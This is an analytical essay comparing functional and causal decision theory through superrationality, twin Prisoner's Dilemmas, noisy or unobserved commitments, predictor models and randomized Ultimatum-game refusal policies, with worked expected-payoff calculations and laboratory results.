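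Whether an FDT agent would keep using FDT depends on what it expects to meet. Arbital describes Upsilon, which fills the opaque box only for agents that one-box *because* that option comes first alphabetically. An FDT agent that expected to deal mostly with Upsilon would have good reason to rewrite itself to choose alphabetically, and so would a causal agent. Arbital calls Upsilon unfair, but an agent about to rewrite itself has to plan for the world it expects. In a world without predictors or copies, a causal agent would have no reason of this kind to abandon CDT.

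Some researchers are trying to prove when an agent's properties would survive its own modifications. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this sort for several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results could show that an agent that already reasons updatelessly would continue to do so. They would not give a causal agent a reason to start, because it would prefer FDT at noon only if it already believed that its choice bears on what the predictor foresaw that morning.

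## Whether similar agents' decisions are linked

Agents that can't make binding commitments or read each other's code may still cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they follow FDT, because each treats its own decision as the decision both will make. This works only if the agents are similar enough.

### Superrationality

This idea is older than FDT. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes inviting twenty friends to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by mail. Each friend made a single choice, without consulting anyone, and it applied against each of the other nineteen at the payoffs given earlier, in dollars. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

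Hofstadter expected most of the players to cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So rational players either all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers that they all cooperate. He called players "superrational" if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on. He thought the argument held even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 revises her opinion of what the other children wrote, without imagining that their answers have changed.

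Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. The cooperators whose motives Hofstadter reports had not followed his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would enjoy $3 won by cooperating more than $10 won by defecting, another friend didn't want to go on record as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closer to following it. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. But he then treated that number as fixed and defected.

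A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will give the same answer but hold that this answer is to defect. Symmetry rules out a mix of answers, but it doesn't show whether rational players would all cooperate or all defect. Hofstadter argues for cooperation by comparing a case in which reason dictates cooperating with one in which it dictates defecting. If reason dictates only one answer, the other case is as impossible as 507 divided by 13 being 49. Schwarz's objection that FDT requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods applies to this argument too.

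Superrational players don't always act alike. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people who cannot communicate may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars if nobody else sends one. If they all reason alike and choose without randomizing, nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each to throw a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up, which gives a 38% chance of exactly one sender. Anyone whose number doesn't come up will be tempted to send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter imagines a button for people with weak wills that throws the die and acts on the result automatically, though he thinks superrational players wouldn't need it.

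### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Advocates of FDT usually replace Hofstadter's twenty friends with an agent and its psychological twin, which reasons exactly as it does. A CDT agent defects because it can't affect the twin's choice. *Psychological Twin Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that EDT and FDT agents both cooperate, the EDT agent because it treats its own choice as evidence of the twin's, and the FDT agent because it reasons that one procedure produces both choices. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes this as a kind of control, since an agent controls its own algorithm and the twin has the same one.

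Few opponents are exact copies, so it is worth working out how close the match must be. Suppose the other player's choice mirrors the agent's with probability *r*, and is otherwise an independent coin flip. The expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: 3*r* + 1.5(1 − *r*) = 1.5 + 1.5*r*

Defect: *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when *r* is greater than 3/7, about 43%. Since independent coin flips match half the time, the two players must make the same choice more than 71% of the time for cooperating to be worth more. The threshold for *r* would fall to a third if the other player always defected when it wasn't mirroring the agent, and rise to a half if it always cooperated in those cases.

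The payoffs matter even more. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does. An *r* of just over 0.1% is then enough to favor cooperating.

EDT and FDT agents can also assign different values of *r* to the same opponent. An EDT agent counts any correlation that remains given what it knows, including one due to a similar upbringing. An FDT agent counts only the chance that the same computation produces both choices. *r* makes no difference to what a CDT agent chooses.

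The link between the decisions of Hofstadter's friends was probably well below the threshold. Suppose a player who defects should expect 30% of the others to cooperate, which is the share who did. Cooperating would then earn more than defecting only if a player who cooperates should expect more than 73% of the others to cooperate. The reasons his friends gave don't suggest a link nearly that strong.

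Similarity can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty former classmates, each alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. If the others choose independently, refraining pays more on average only if each of them is at least 88.6% likely to refrain. A player who notices a slight hesitation in herself may infer that the others are hesitating too, which gives her more reason to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought clever players would succumb to it faster.

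### When do two systems run the same function?

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no objective fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The foreign machine computes the negative of each answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but it does the same sums in different notation if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is a matter of interpretation, and so is whether an agent and its twin run the same algorithm.

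Most theories of computation also allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match an FDT agent's algorithm under some interpretation, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

One reader replied that the lack of a precise definition is a problem for anyone who wants to program FDT into a machine or define the correct action exactly. But he would be shocked if the intuitive notion of similar reasoning didn't matter in roughly the way FDT suggests. Another reply pointed out that people who think minds are computations already need facts about which computations are running.

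*Pragmatic FDT*, a proposal from July 2026, tries to turn the intuitive notion into a procedure. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives those of the other. The two calculators pass this test, so nobody has to decide what the minus sign means. The agent works out what CDT recommends, then looks for processes that match its own decision-making. It weights each possible match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if that has higher expected utility. To find a match, the agent can compare code, test both processes on many inputs, or look for an input on which they differ. A match can be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond to a low offer in the same way but have little else in common.

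This seems a good answer to the economy example, since nobody has found a match between an agent's reasoning and the US economy that the agent could use. It also makes the link a matter of probability, like *r* in the calculation above. That helps answer MacAskill's worry that if we gradually turned a mindless process into a predictor, FDT's advice would suddenly flip at some arbitrary point. With a graded link, the advice flips where the two options are almost equally good, as in any theory that maximises expected utility. If the link were all or nothing, the value of cooperating would jump too, and the objection would be harder to answer.

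But the pragmatic agent will often fail to find a match and will fall back on CDT. Two similar agents might then both defect because neither could confirm that they were similar. Matches are easiest to confirm when agents can read each other's source code, but causal agents can also cooperate in that case by submitting conditional programs.

### Sharing a theory without sharing a procedure

MIRI claims that two agents who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because each is in effect choosing for both. The claim covers many more agents than exact copies.

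DiGiovanni objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a decision theory is only one part of how an agent reaches a decision. Two agents that follow FDT may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. He accepts that very capable agents will converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem, but when agents deal with each other, the most effective method depends on whom they expect to meet. Agents with different histories may therefore end up with different procedures, and for the same reason they may not converge on fair demands.

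Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that small differences between FDT agents' decision procedures are enough to make them defect. No real agent can carry out all the calculations of an ideal decision theory, so each uses an approximation. Two agents will almost certainly approximate FDT in different ways, and so compute different functions. Both approximations depend on the ideal theory but not on each other. So when an FDT agent imagines its own approximation giving a different answer, the other agent's answer stays the same. Defecting then gives each agent a better outcome whatever the other does, so both defect.

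In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent cooperates with a twin that runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm. Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation should be enough. The two agents might happen to use exactly the same algorithm, but Kollin thinks there are so many possible algorithms that the chance is too small to matter.

Kollin prefers a version of updateless reasoning that uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does. The agent estimates how likely the other agent is to cooperate given that its own approximation of the ideal theory outputs "cooperate". Two approximations of the same ideal theory will tend to give the same output, so this probability may be high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

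One objection is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough for both agents to do exactly what the ideal theory recommends, even if they have to approximate it in other situations. Kollin replies that they would still share a function only if they followed the ideal theory in exactly the same situations. An agent with more computing power would probably follow it in more situations.

Each agent could instead reason as if it were the ideal theory, whose answer does influence the other agent's approximation. Kollin argues that this fails when both agents do it, because each then expects the other to cooperate regardless and sees a chance to exploit the other.

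One reader thought Kollin took the diagrams too literally. An agent includes decision functions in its model of the world because they help it predict the results of its choices, and different agents may reasonably draw the model differently. An agent could then represent the reasoning it shares with a similar agent as a single variable.

Whether FDT counts two agents' decisions as linked should depend on what the agents share. If both procedures rely on the same calculation before choosing, a different answer to that calculation would change both choices, and FDT can count the link. If the procedures merely tend to agree because similar people designed them, the link is a correlation with a common cause, like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion case. FDT ignores such links by design, so an agent that wants to count them needs a decision theory closer to EDT.

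Kollin doesn't claim that the conditional version guarantees cooperation. Agents that started from different principles might not be similar enough, and less capable agents might overlook the correlation. Kollin also says that no neutral standard shows one version to be better, and addresses the argument to people who already want similar agents to cooperate. The argument still weakens the case for FDT as an alternative to commitments, because capable agents might keep defecting against one another even if they all adopted FDT.

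### How common are these links?

Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that people's decisions are constantly linked to what others know about them, because people leak information about how they will decide through their faces, posture and habits, and others act on it. When he needed half a dozen team leads at Google to approve a project, he pitched it to each one differently, based on how he expected them to decide. He also describes two unreliable acquaintances who blame bad luck for their trouble keeping jobs. Whenever they let people down, they think it is their best option, but they can't act unreliably and still seem reliable to others.

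Soares accepts that many of these situations cause no trouble for CDT, because the leak has little effect on the payoffs. In others, a sense of honour or a concern for reputation leads people to do well anyway. DiGiovanni calls a problem Newcomblike only if the non-causal link is strong enough to affect which act is best, so they disagree partly about what "Newcomblike" means. They also disagree about how much of the link remains once people account for what they know about themselves.

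DiGiovanni relies here on the *tickle defence*, which philosophers originally used to defend EDT in cases like the smoking lesion. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". A person who feels the craving already has the bad news about her arteries. If the lesion affects her choice only through the craving, then:

P(lesion | craving, smokes) = P(lesion | craving, abstains)

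Knowing about the craving "screens off" the correlation, so her choice gives no further evidence about the lesion. An EDT agent that knows its own motives can therefore smoke.

DiGiovanni applies this to the leaks Soares describes. Untrustworthy people may tend both to cheat and to have shifty expressions. But someone who already knows how trustworthy she is and what she is thinking about learns little more about her expression from whether she goes on to cheat. He suggests that the giveaway expression is caused, in the ordinary sense, by seriously considering cheating. He also thinks a poker player who controls her face is using it to send useful signals. One reader objected that trying to look like someone who won't fold is not quite the same as being one. DiGiovanni replied that people become a certain kind of person by cultivating habits, and that these habits have causal effects on how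 others treat them.

The payoffs in Soares's job interview show how much the tickle defence has to achieve. A candidate who makes a confident first impression gets a job worth $100,000 whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if she acts timidly and loses the equivalent of $10 if she acts boldly, because people laugh at her. Once she has made her first impression, timidity is never worse and may save her $10, but candidates who know they will be timid look shy from the start.

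At these payoffs, an EDT agent should be bold if boldness makes it even a hundredth of a percentage point more likely that she came across as confident. DiGiovanni thinks that candidates understand their own motives well enough, though not perfectly, to remove any correlation that matters. This is a demanding standard when only $10 is at risk. If being laughed at were as bad as losing $10,000, boldness might have to raise the probability by up to ten percentage points, and the defence would be much more plausible.

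The defence also works less well against FDT than against EDT. Suppose the candidate can tell that she came across as shy. Acting boldly then gives her no evidence that she made a confident first impression, so an EDT agent will be timid. An FDT agent doesn't condition on what it has observed. If it had been disposed to be bold even after a shy start, it would have foreseen this and looked confident, so it acts boldly and accepts the $10 loss. The same reasoning leads it to pay the driver in the city.

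Self-knowledge can't break the link between exact copies, because they have the same motives and will get from motive to choice in the same way. But self-knowledge may remove most of the link between people who are only roughly alike. Once Buresh knew he was inclined to cooperate a third of the time, his eventual decision to defect gave him little further evidence about the other players.

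## When a prior commitment cannot be observed

An agent can benefit from binding itself even without a twin, but only if somebody else knows that it has done so. Schelling's house buyer gained from his bet only if the seller heard about it in time. Advocates of FDT claim that their agents can get the benefits of commitment even when nobody has seen them commit, so it matters exactly what the other side has to know.

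*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the value of commitment with the following game. The first number in each cell is again the row player's payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player gets 1 more from U than from D whatever the column player does. The column player prefers L if the row player plays U, and R if it plays D. If neither can commit, the column player expects U and plays L, and each gets 1. If the row player commits to D and can show the column player that it has, she plays R and the row player gets 2.

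Merely announcing D doesn't work. Conitzer points out that the row player would always gain 1 by going back on its word, so the column player would expect this and play L anyway.

Suppose the row player binds itself to D in secret. The column player has learned nothing, so she still plays L. The row player must play D and gets 0, which is worse than if it had never bound itself. In standard game theory, a secret commitment to D is the same as choosing D in a game where both players move at once.

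The column player might suspect a secret commitment, and she would play R if she thought more than half of row players had made one. But then an uncommitted row player would get 3 and a committed one only 2, so row players would stop committing and she would go back to playing L.

The row player can earn more than 2 by visibly committing to odds instead of a single move. If the column player knows that the row player will play D 51% of the time and U 49% of the time, R is still slightly better for her, and the row player averages 2.49. Moving the odds closer to even brings that average as close to 2.5 as the row player likes. The column player has to know the odds, but she must not see which move comes up before she chooses her own.

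### Commitments that may be misread

Most real commitments are only partly visible. Suppose the row player makes an irrevocable move, and the column player then sees a report of it that is wrong with probability *e*. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small *e* eliminates the advantage of moving first.

His result concerns pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. The row player can't choose D in such an equilibrium. If he did, the column player would expect D, treat any report of U as an error, and play R whatever the report showed. The row player could then switch to U and get 3. The only pure equilibrium is the no-commitment outcome, in which the row player chooses U and the column player plays L whatever she sees.

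Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome of a perfectly visible commitment. In Conitzer's game, we can find it in three steps:

1. Suppose the column player always plays R after a report of D, and sometimes plays R after a report of U. She will randomise after a report of U only if D and U are then equally likely. If the row player chooses D with probability *x*, a mistaken report of U has probability *xe*, and a correct one has probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *e*). These are equal when *x* = 1 − *e*.
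2. The row player must also be willing to randomise. Let *s* be the probability that the column player plays R after a report of U. Choosing D is worth 2[(1 − *e*) + *es*] and choosing U is worth 1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*s*]. These are equal when *s* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).
3. If *e* is 0.01, the row player chooses D 99% of the time, and the column player plays R after about 49% of reports of U. The row player averages about 1.99, almost as much as it would from a perfectly visible commitment.

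The row player averages 1.875 if a tenth of reports are wrong, and 1.5 if a quarter are. If more than a quarter are wrong, this equilibrium disappears, because *s* would have to be negative. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit by computer for Bagwell's example, which has the same incentives as Conitzer's game. In a third equilibrium, the row player chooses D only with probability *e*. At 1% noise, it then averages about 1.01, barely more than without any commitment.

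So there are three equilibria, and only one preserves most of the value of commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens show that a theory for choosing among equilibria, based on work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, selects that one. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows a weaker result for games with more players. Unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, small noise approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes that perfect observation would allow.

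However, the favourable equilibrium has a weakness. At 1% noise, the column player averages 0.99 in it, the same as she would if she ignored the reports and always played R. She therefore gains nothing by paying attention to them, but the row player has an incentive to choose D only if she does.

### How doubt restores the value of commitment

Bagwell's argument requires the column player to be certain, before she sees any report, of what the row player has done. In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) think this certainty is unrealistic, because people are nearly always a little unsure of one another's rationality, preferences or beliefs. They cite Giovanni Maggi, who showed in 1999 that commitment can regain its value even in pure equilibria if the first mover has private information about its own payoffs.

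A very small amount of doubt is enough to change the result in Conitzer's game. Suppose 5% of row players always choose U, out of habit or spite, and the rest choose D. Reports are wrong 1% of the time. The probability of a correct report of U is then 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95%, and the probability of a false one is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. A column player who sees a report of U should therefore believe it and play L.

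Since the column player now acts on what she sees, an ordinary row player averages 1.98 from D and 1.02 from U. All the ordinary players can therefore choose D in equilibrium without randomising. With 1% of reports wrong, this equilibrium exists for any share of stubborn players between 1% and 99%. The no-commitment outcome is still an equilibrium, so commitment isn't guaranteed to succeed.

A report that sometimes fails to arrive also undermines commitment much less than one that is sometimes false. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer study games in which the second mover sees the first mover's choice with probability *p*, and otherwise knows that she has seen nothing. In Conitzer's game, choosing D is then worth 2*p* − 1 more than choosing U, whatever the column player does when she sees nothing. So the row player should choose D if she is more likely than not to see its move. An error rate of 1%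 rules out a pure equilibrium with D, but a 49% chance that she sees nothing does not, because when she does see the move, she has no reason to think she has misread it.

### When looking costs something

Sometimes the column player must pay to find out whether the row player has made a commitment. The economist Felix Várdy studied this case in 2004 and found, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, that commitment is worthless in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the cost. In such an equilibrium the column player already knows what the row player will do, so she won't pay to see it. Since she won't look, the row player has no reason to choose D.

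Again there is a better mixed equilibrium if the cost is low enough. In Conitzer's game, let the cost of looking be *c*, less than half a point. The row player chooses D with probability 1 − *c*. The column player looks half the time, and plays R when she doesn't look. If she looks, she chooses the right reply and gets 1 − *c*. If she plays R without looking, she also averages 1 − *c*. The row player gets 2 from D whether or not she looks. From U it gets 1 if she looks and 3 if she doesn't, which also averages 2. The row player therefore still gets the full value of commitment, because random inspections are enough to keep it playing D most of the time.

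This solution is not available in many games where players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce or what price to charge. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games of this kind, a small cost of observing the first mover leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe the first mover. But this result also depends on perfect rationality. If players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, commitment regains its value, because the second mover can learn something by looking, as she could when some row players were stubborn.

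### What happened in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's result on students in Berlin. The game had the same incentives as Conitzer's, with payments in German marks. The first mover wrote their choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an open envelope. The players then drew a numbered chip from an urn to determine whether the experimenters would write a true or false report of that choice on the outside. The experimenters wrote the report and closed the envelope, and the second mover saw only the report before choosing. Nobody played the same opponent twice.

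The table gives the number of first movers who chose the equivalent of D.

| Chance of a false report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At first, heavy noise discouraged first movers from committing, as Bagwell's result would suggest. But with experience they committed more often, because second movers generally believed the reports. In the noisy games, second movers who saw a report of D played the equivalent of L only 16 of 212 times. Commitment ended up more common with 1% noise than with none. Huck and Müller suspect that the students in the noiseless game got bored and began varying their choices.

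Van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium predicts that 99% of first movers will choose D at 1% noise, and 90% at 10% noise. The last-round results of the 1% game and the ten-round 10% game are statistically compatible with this, although the groups were small. In the last round of the five-round 10% game, only 70% of first movers chose D, but the share was still rising. Second movers saw too few reports of U to provide a good test of their responses. Morgan and Várdy ran a similar experiment in which second movers had to pay to see the first mover's choice. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, commitment kept its value when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive.

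These experiments show that people rarely reason the way Bagwell's result requires. They are weaker evidence about very capable agents, which might reason that way. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer mention a study by Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag, who found that almost all the evolutionary and learning processes they modelled led to the no-commitment outcome. The students' behaviour may therefore have depended on their readiness to take reports at face value. But even a perfect reasoner should take a report seriously if it is unsure what kind of agent it is dealing with.

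### Prediction as a substitute for observation

So far, the column player has observed the row player's move. An FDT agent in the row player's position hopes to benefit when she observes no move or commitment but has a good model of how the agent makes decisions. Suppose she predicts the agent's move and plays the best reply to her prediction, which is right with probability *a* whichever move the agent makes.

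An FDT agent expects the forecast to vary with the output of its own decision function. Its expected payoffs are:

D: 2*a*

U: *a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 − 2*a*

It therefore plays D only if *a* is greater than 3/4. If the forecast is 99% accurate, D is worth 1.98 and U is worth 1.02. A CDT agent that has not bound itself treats the forecast as fixed. U then seems to be worth 1 more than D whatever the forecast is, so the agent plays U and averages 1.02.

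The threshold is the same as for noisy reports, because a model that is right with probability *a* is as informative as a report that is wrong with probability 1 − *a*. An accurate prediction can therefore replace observing a commitment. If the prediction is no better than a coin toss, an FDT agent plays U just as a causal agent does, because a completely hidden disposition has no value under FDT either.

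A causal agent can also average 1.98 if it binds itself to D before the column player examines it, because her model of the agent will include the commitment even if she never saw the agent make it.

If her model can predict the probability that an agent will play D, an FDT agent would play D only slightly more than half the time and would average almost 2.5. This is the same strategy as the best visible commitment in Conitzer's game, but without the binding device. Her model would also have to be much more precise, because she has to distinguish an agent that plays D 51% of the time from one that plays it 49%.

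### When the column player stops consulting her model

Bagwell's argument seems to threaten this result. Suppose the column player knows that the row player follows FDT, and works out that FDT recommends D. If her model forecasts U, she will assume the forecast is wrong and play R anyway. But if she plays R whatever the model forecasts, an FDT agent would do better by playing U, which gives it a payoff of 3, so she should have expected U and played L.

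An advocate of FDT can answer that working out what FDT recommends is also a way of modelling the agent. If the agent's decision function had returned U, correct reasoning about that function would have led her to expect U. She has stopped consulting one model because she trusts another more. As long as her own reasoning would track the agent's choice more than three quarters of the time, D is still the better output. Bagwell's argument does not apply here. The first mover in his game can't give this answer, because if the second mover ignores the report, nothing else connects her choice to his move.

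The argument applies again if the column player's confidence comes from somewhere else. Suppose 90% of the agents she has met played D, and her model of a new agent is right 80% of the time. Even if the model forecasts U, D remains more likely, since 0.9 × 0.2 is 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 is 0.08. She will therefore play R whatever the model forecasts. If the new agent's choice has no bearing on her past experience, FDT recommends U, which yields 3.

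If enough agents did this that the share playing D fell to 80%, she would be indifferent between L and R after a forecast of U, and could start using her model again. The same balance holds in van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, where the row player commits exactly as often as the reports are accurate.

An FDT agent might escape this if the agents she had met all ran the same decision function as it does. Its output would then determine both her past experience and her forecast, so D would be worth 2 and U would be worth 1. But if the earlier agents merely tended to behave like it, the agent wouldn't treat its output as determining her past experience. Whether it should play D therefore depends on what her confidence is based on, which the agent may find hard to discover.

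### Acting as if one had moved first

Game theorists and philosophers discussed a similar idea before FDT. McClennen considered a rule that tells a player to judge each strategy by how well it would do against an opponent who had foreseen it and chosen the best reply. A player who follows this rule acts as if it moved first and the opponent saw the move, even when both players move at once. McClennen thought the rule was ridiculous, but he argued that it followed from the standard assumption in game theory that a rational opponent will already have foreseen whatever a rational player decides. He took this to discredit the assumption.

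Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agreed that the rule was ridiculous but denied that it followed. In Chicken, a driver who dares gets 4 if the other has foreseen it and swerves, while a driver who swerves gets only 1 if the other has foreseen it and dares. Under the rule, both drivers therefore dare, and they crash. In Conitzer's game, the rule recommends D, but the row player gets 0 if the column player has not foreseen this and plays L.

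Gibbard traced the mistake to confusing two readings of "if". A player may reasonably believe "if I am going to play D, then she expects me to play D", because it trusts both itself and her to work out what is rational. It doesn't follow that "if I were to play D, she would expect it". If U is the rational move, she expects U, and a player that chose D would surprise her.

His example is a person who has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice form. She is good at arithmetic, so she can say that if she is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But preferring $130 to $125 still gives her no reason to mark $130, because her answer doesn't change the sum.

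This is a good objection to an agent that assumes others will foresee whatever it does simply because everyone is rational. It is less effective against FDT when the column player has a detailed model of the particular agent. Gibbard's opponent works out what a rational player would do, so it would be wrong about a player that did something else. A detailed model of the agent might predict that departure, and FDT requires the model to be right more than three quarters of the time in Conitzer's game. Gibbard also helped develop causal decision theory, so he would probably still object to treating an earlier forecast as something that varies with the choice.

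FDT also doesn't recommend McClennen's rule in every game. When an FDT agent plays Chicken against an exact copy, it compares the payoff if both swerve (3) with the payoff if both dare (0), so it swerves. It acts as if it had moved first only when it thinks the other player is responding to a model of it.

Two players can't always both have such a model, even if each can inspect the other's program. Gibbard describes two robots who must each choose a foot to jump on. The first tries to match the second's choice, and the second tries to avoid a match. Each can inspect the other's program, and neither can randomise. If both could predict each other in time, the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one robot must fail to predict the other, despite having complete information about its program.

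### Whether others would believe an updateless agent

In Conitzer's game, the row player chooses without learning anything about the column player's move. Updatelessness matters when an agent must act after receiving what it wanted, like the hitchhiker who has reached the city. The hitchhiker benefits from being willing to pay only if the driver believed in the desert that the hitchhiker would pay after reaching the city.

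In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that agents could easily establish this. Ordinary reasoning, which takes new information into account, works well in the vast majority of decisions. An agent used to relying on it would have to overcome a strong tendency to use it in the one decision where updatelessness mattered. It would also have to work out, after the fact, which act would have looked best beforehand. DiGiovanni allows that this might be easier for AI systems than for people. But if the other side knows that ordinary reasoning is the default, it may not believe that this agent is an exception.

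Claiming to be updateless would not help. Suppose the driver can't read faces and asks each stranded agent whether it is updateless. An agent that would refuse to pay has as much reason to say yes as one that would pay, since its life is at stake. She learns nothing from the answer, just as the column player learned nothing from the row player's announcement of D. She needs evidence that an impostor couldn't easily produce, such as the agent's source code or an accurate record of how it behaved when it had nothing further to gain.

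An FDT agent therefore doesn't need a binding device, but it still needs others to understand how it reasons. A contract may even be easier to verify than a way of reasoning. The driver can check that an agent has signed an enforceable contract without knowing anything about its decision theory. To rely on the agent's updatelessness, she would have to know how it will reason in a future situation where it will be tempted to reason differently.

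### A fair demand that nobody has seen

DiGiovanni applies the point about observation to bargaining. He considers an agent that commits to a fair demand even though a more aggressive one looks better ex ante, given what the agent wants and believes. The other bargainers don't observe this commitment before they make their own. He doubts that selection would favour such commitments strongly enough to make capable agents reliably fair.

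Suppose two agents divide $10 by each naming a demand at the same time. If the demands add up to more than $10, neither gets anything. One agent believes there is a 70% chance that its counterpart will ask for $2 and a 30% chance that it will ask for $5. If the agent asks for $5, it is sure to get it. If it asks for $8, it has a 70% chance of getting it, which is worth $5.60 on average. An unseen commitment to ask for $5 doesn't lead any counterpart to ask for less, so it costs the agent 60 cents on average.

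One reader of DiGiovanni's essay pointed out that agents may have other reasons to make moderate demands. They might be able to simulate the counterpart, or know from experience that most agents reject unfair offers. This is right, but these reasons work by changing what the agent believes. In the example, if a causal agent thought there was less than a 62.5% chance that its counterpart would ask for only $2, asking for $5 would be better even without a commitment. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are generally riskier than fair ones.

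An FDT agent could have a further reason to ask for a fair $5 if its demand is linked to its counterpart's. Suppose that, with probability *r*, both demands come from the same computation, so the counterpart asks for whatever the agent asks for, and that otherwise the counterpart behaves as before. Asking for $8 is then worth $5.60 × (1 − *r*), because two linked demands for $8 leave both agents with nothing. Asking for $5 is still worth $5, so it is the better demand if *r* is more than about 11%.

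So in this example, even a fairly weak link would be enough. The link must be stronger if the agent is more confident that unlinked counterparts will give way. At 95% confidence, *r* would have to be above 34%. DiGiovanni's doubts about links between agents that merely share a decision theory apply here too. He disputes the claim that practically all capable agents would avoid disastrous conflict by making fair demands. Anyone defending that claim through FDT alone would have to show that the links are strong enough in nearly every pair of agents that might bargain without first seeing each other's commitments.

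## Facing a counterpart that may already be committed

In the Ultimatum game, an agent may have to respond to an unfair demand. Suppose the proposer keeps $6 of the $10 and offers the responder $4. The responder can't tell whether the proposer bound itself to this split before they met, is falsely claiming to have done so, or simply expects the responder to give way. A responder that always accepts invites offers of $1. But refusing costs it $4, and a proposer that really had bound itself could not have offered more.

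### Refusing some of the time

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests that the responder refuse unfair offers at random, just often enough that the proposer earns less on average than it would from a fair offer. Suppose the two are splitting $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability *p*, the proposer earns an average of 6*p* dollars. A fair offer would earn it $5, so the responder sets *p* slightly below 5/6.

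By the same reasoning, the agent accepts a proposer's claim to *d* dollars with probability just under 5/*d*. Yudkowsky raises this fraction to the power of 1.01, so the proposer's average payoff falls slightly with each extra dollar it claims.

| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
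| $7 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Refusing everything under $5 would also deter unfair offers, but two agents whose ideas of a fair share differed by one cent would then always end up with nothing. With random refusals, they nearly always reach a deal. A proposer can also protect itself by randomizing. If a responder insists on $9, Yudkowsky suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that the responder averages only $4.50 because it refuses the $1.

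The policy wastes $10 whenever the responder refuses. Yudkowsky proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that every bargaining solution either creates some waste or gives agents a reason to misrepresent what they want. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the policy from a formal decision theory. He gets the fair share of $5 from the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, rather than from FDT. A causal agent could bind itself to the same odds of refusal, provided proposers would find out in time.

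Human responders are harsher than this. In experimental results Yudkowsky cites, people accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer facing them would average $4.74 by keeping $6, but only $3.15 by keeping $7. Responders who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 92% of $4 offers, so keeping $6 against them earned $5.52 on average, more than a fair offer did.

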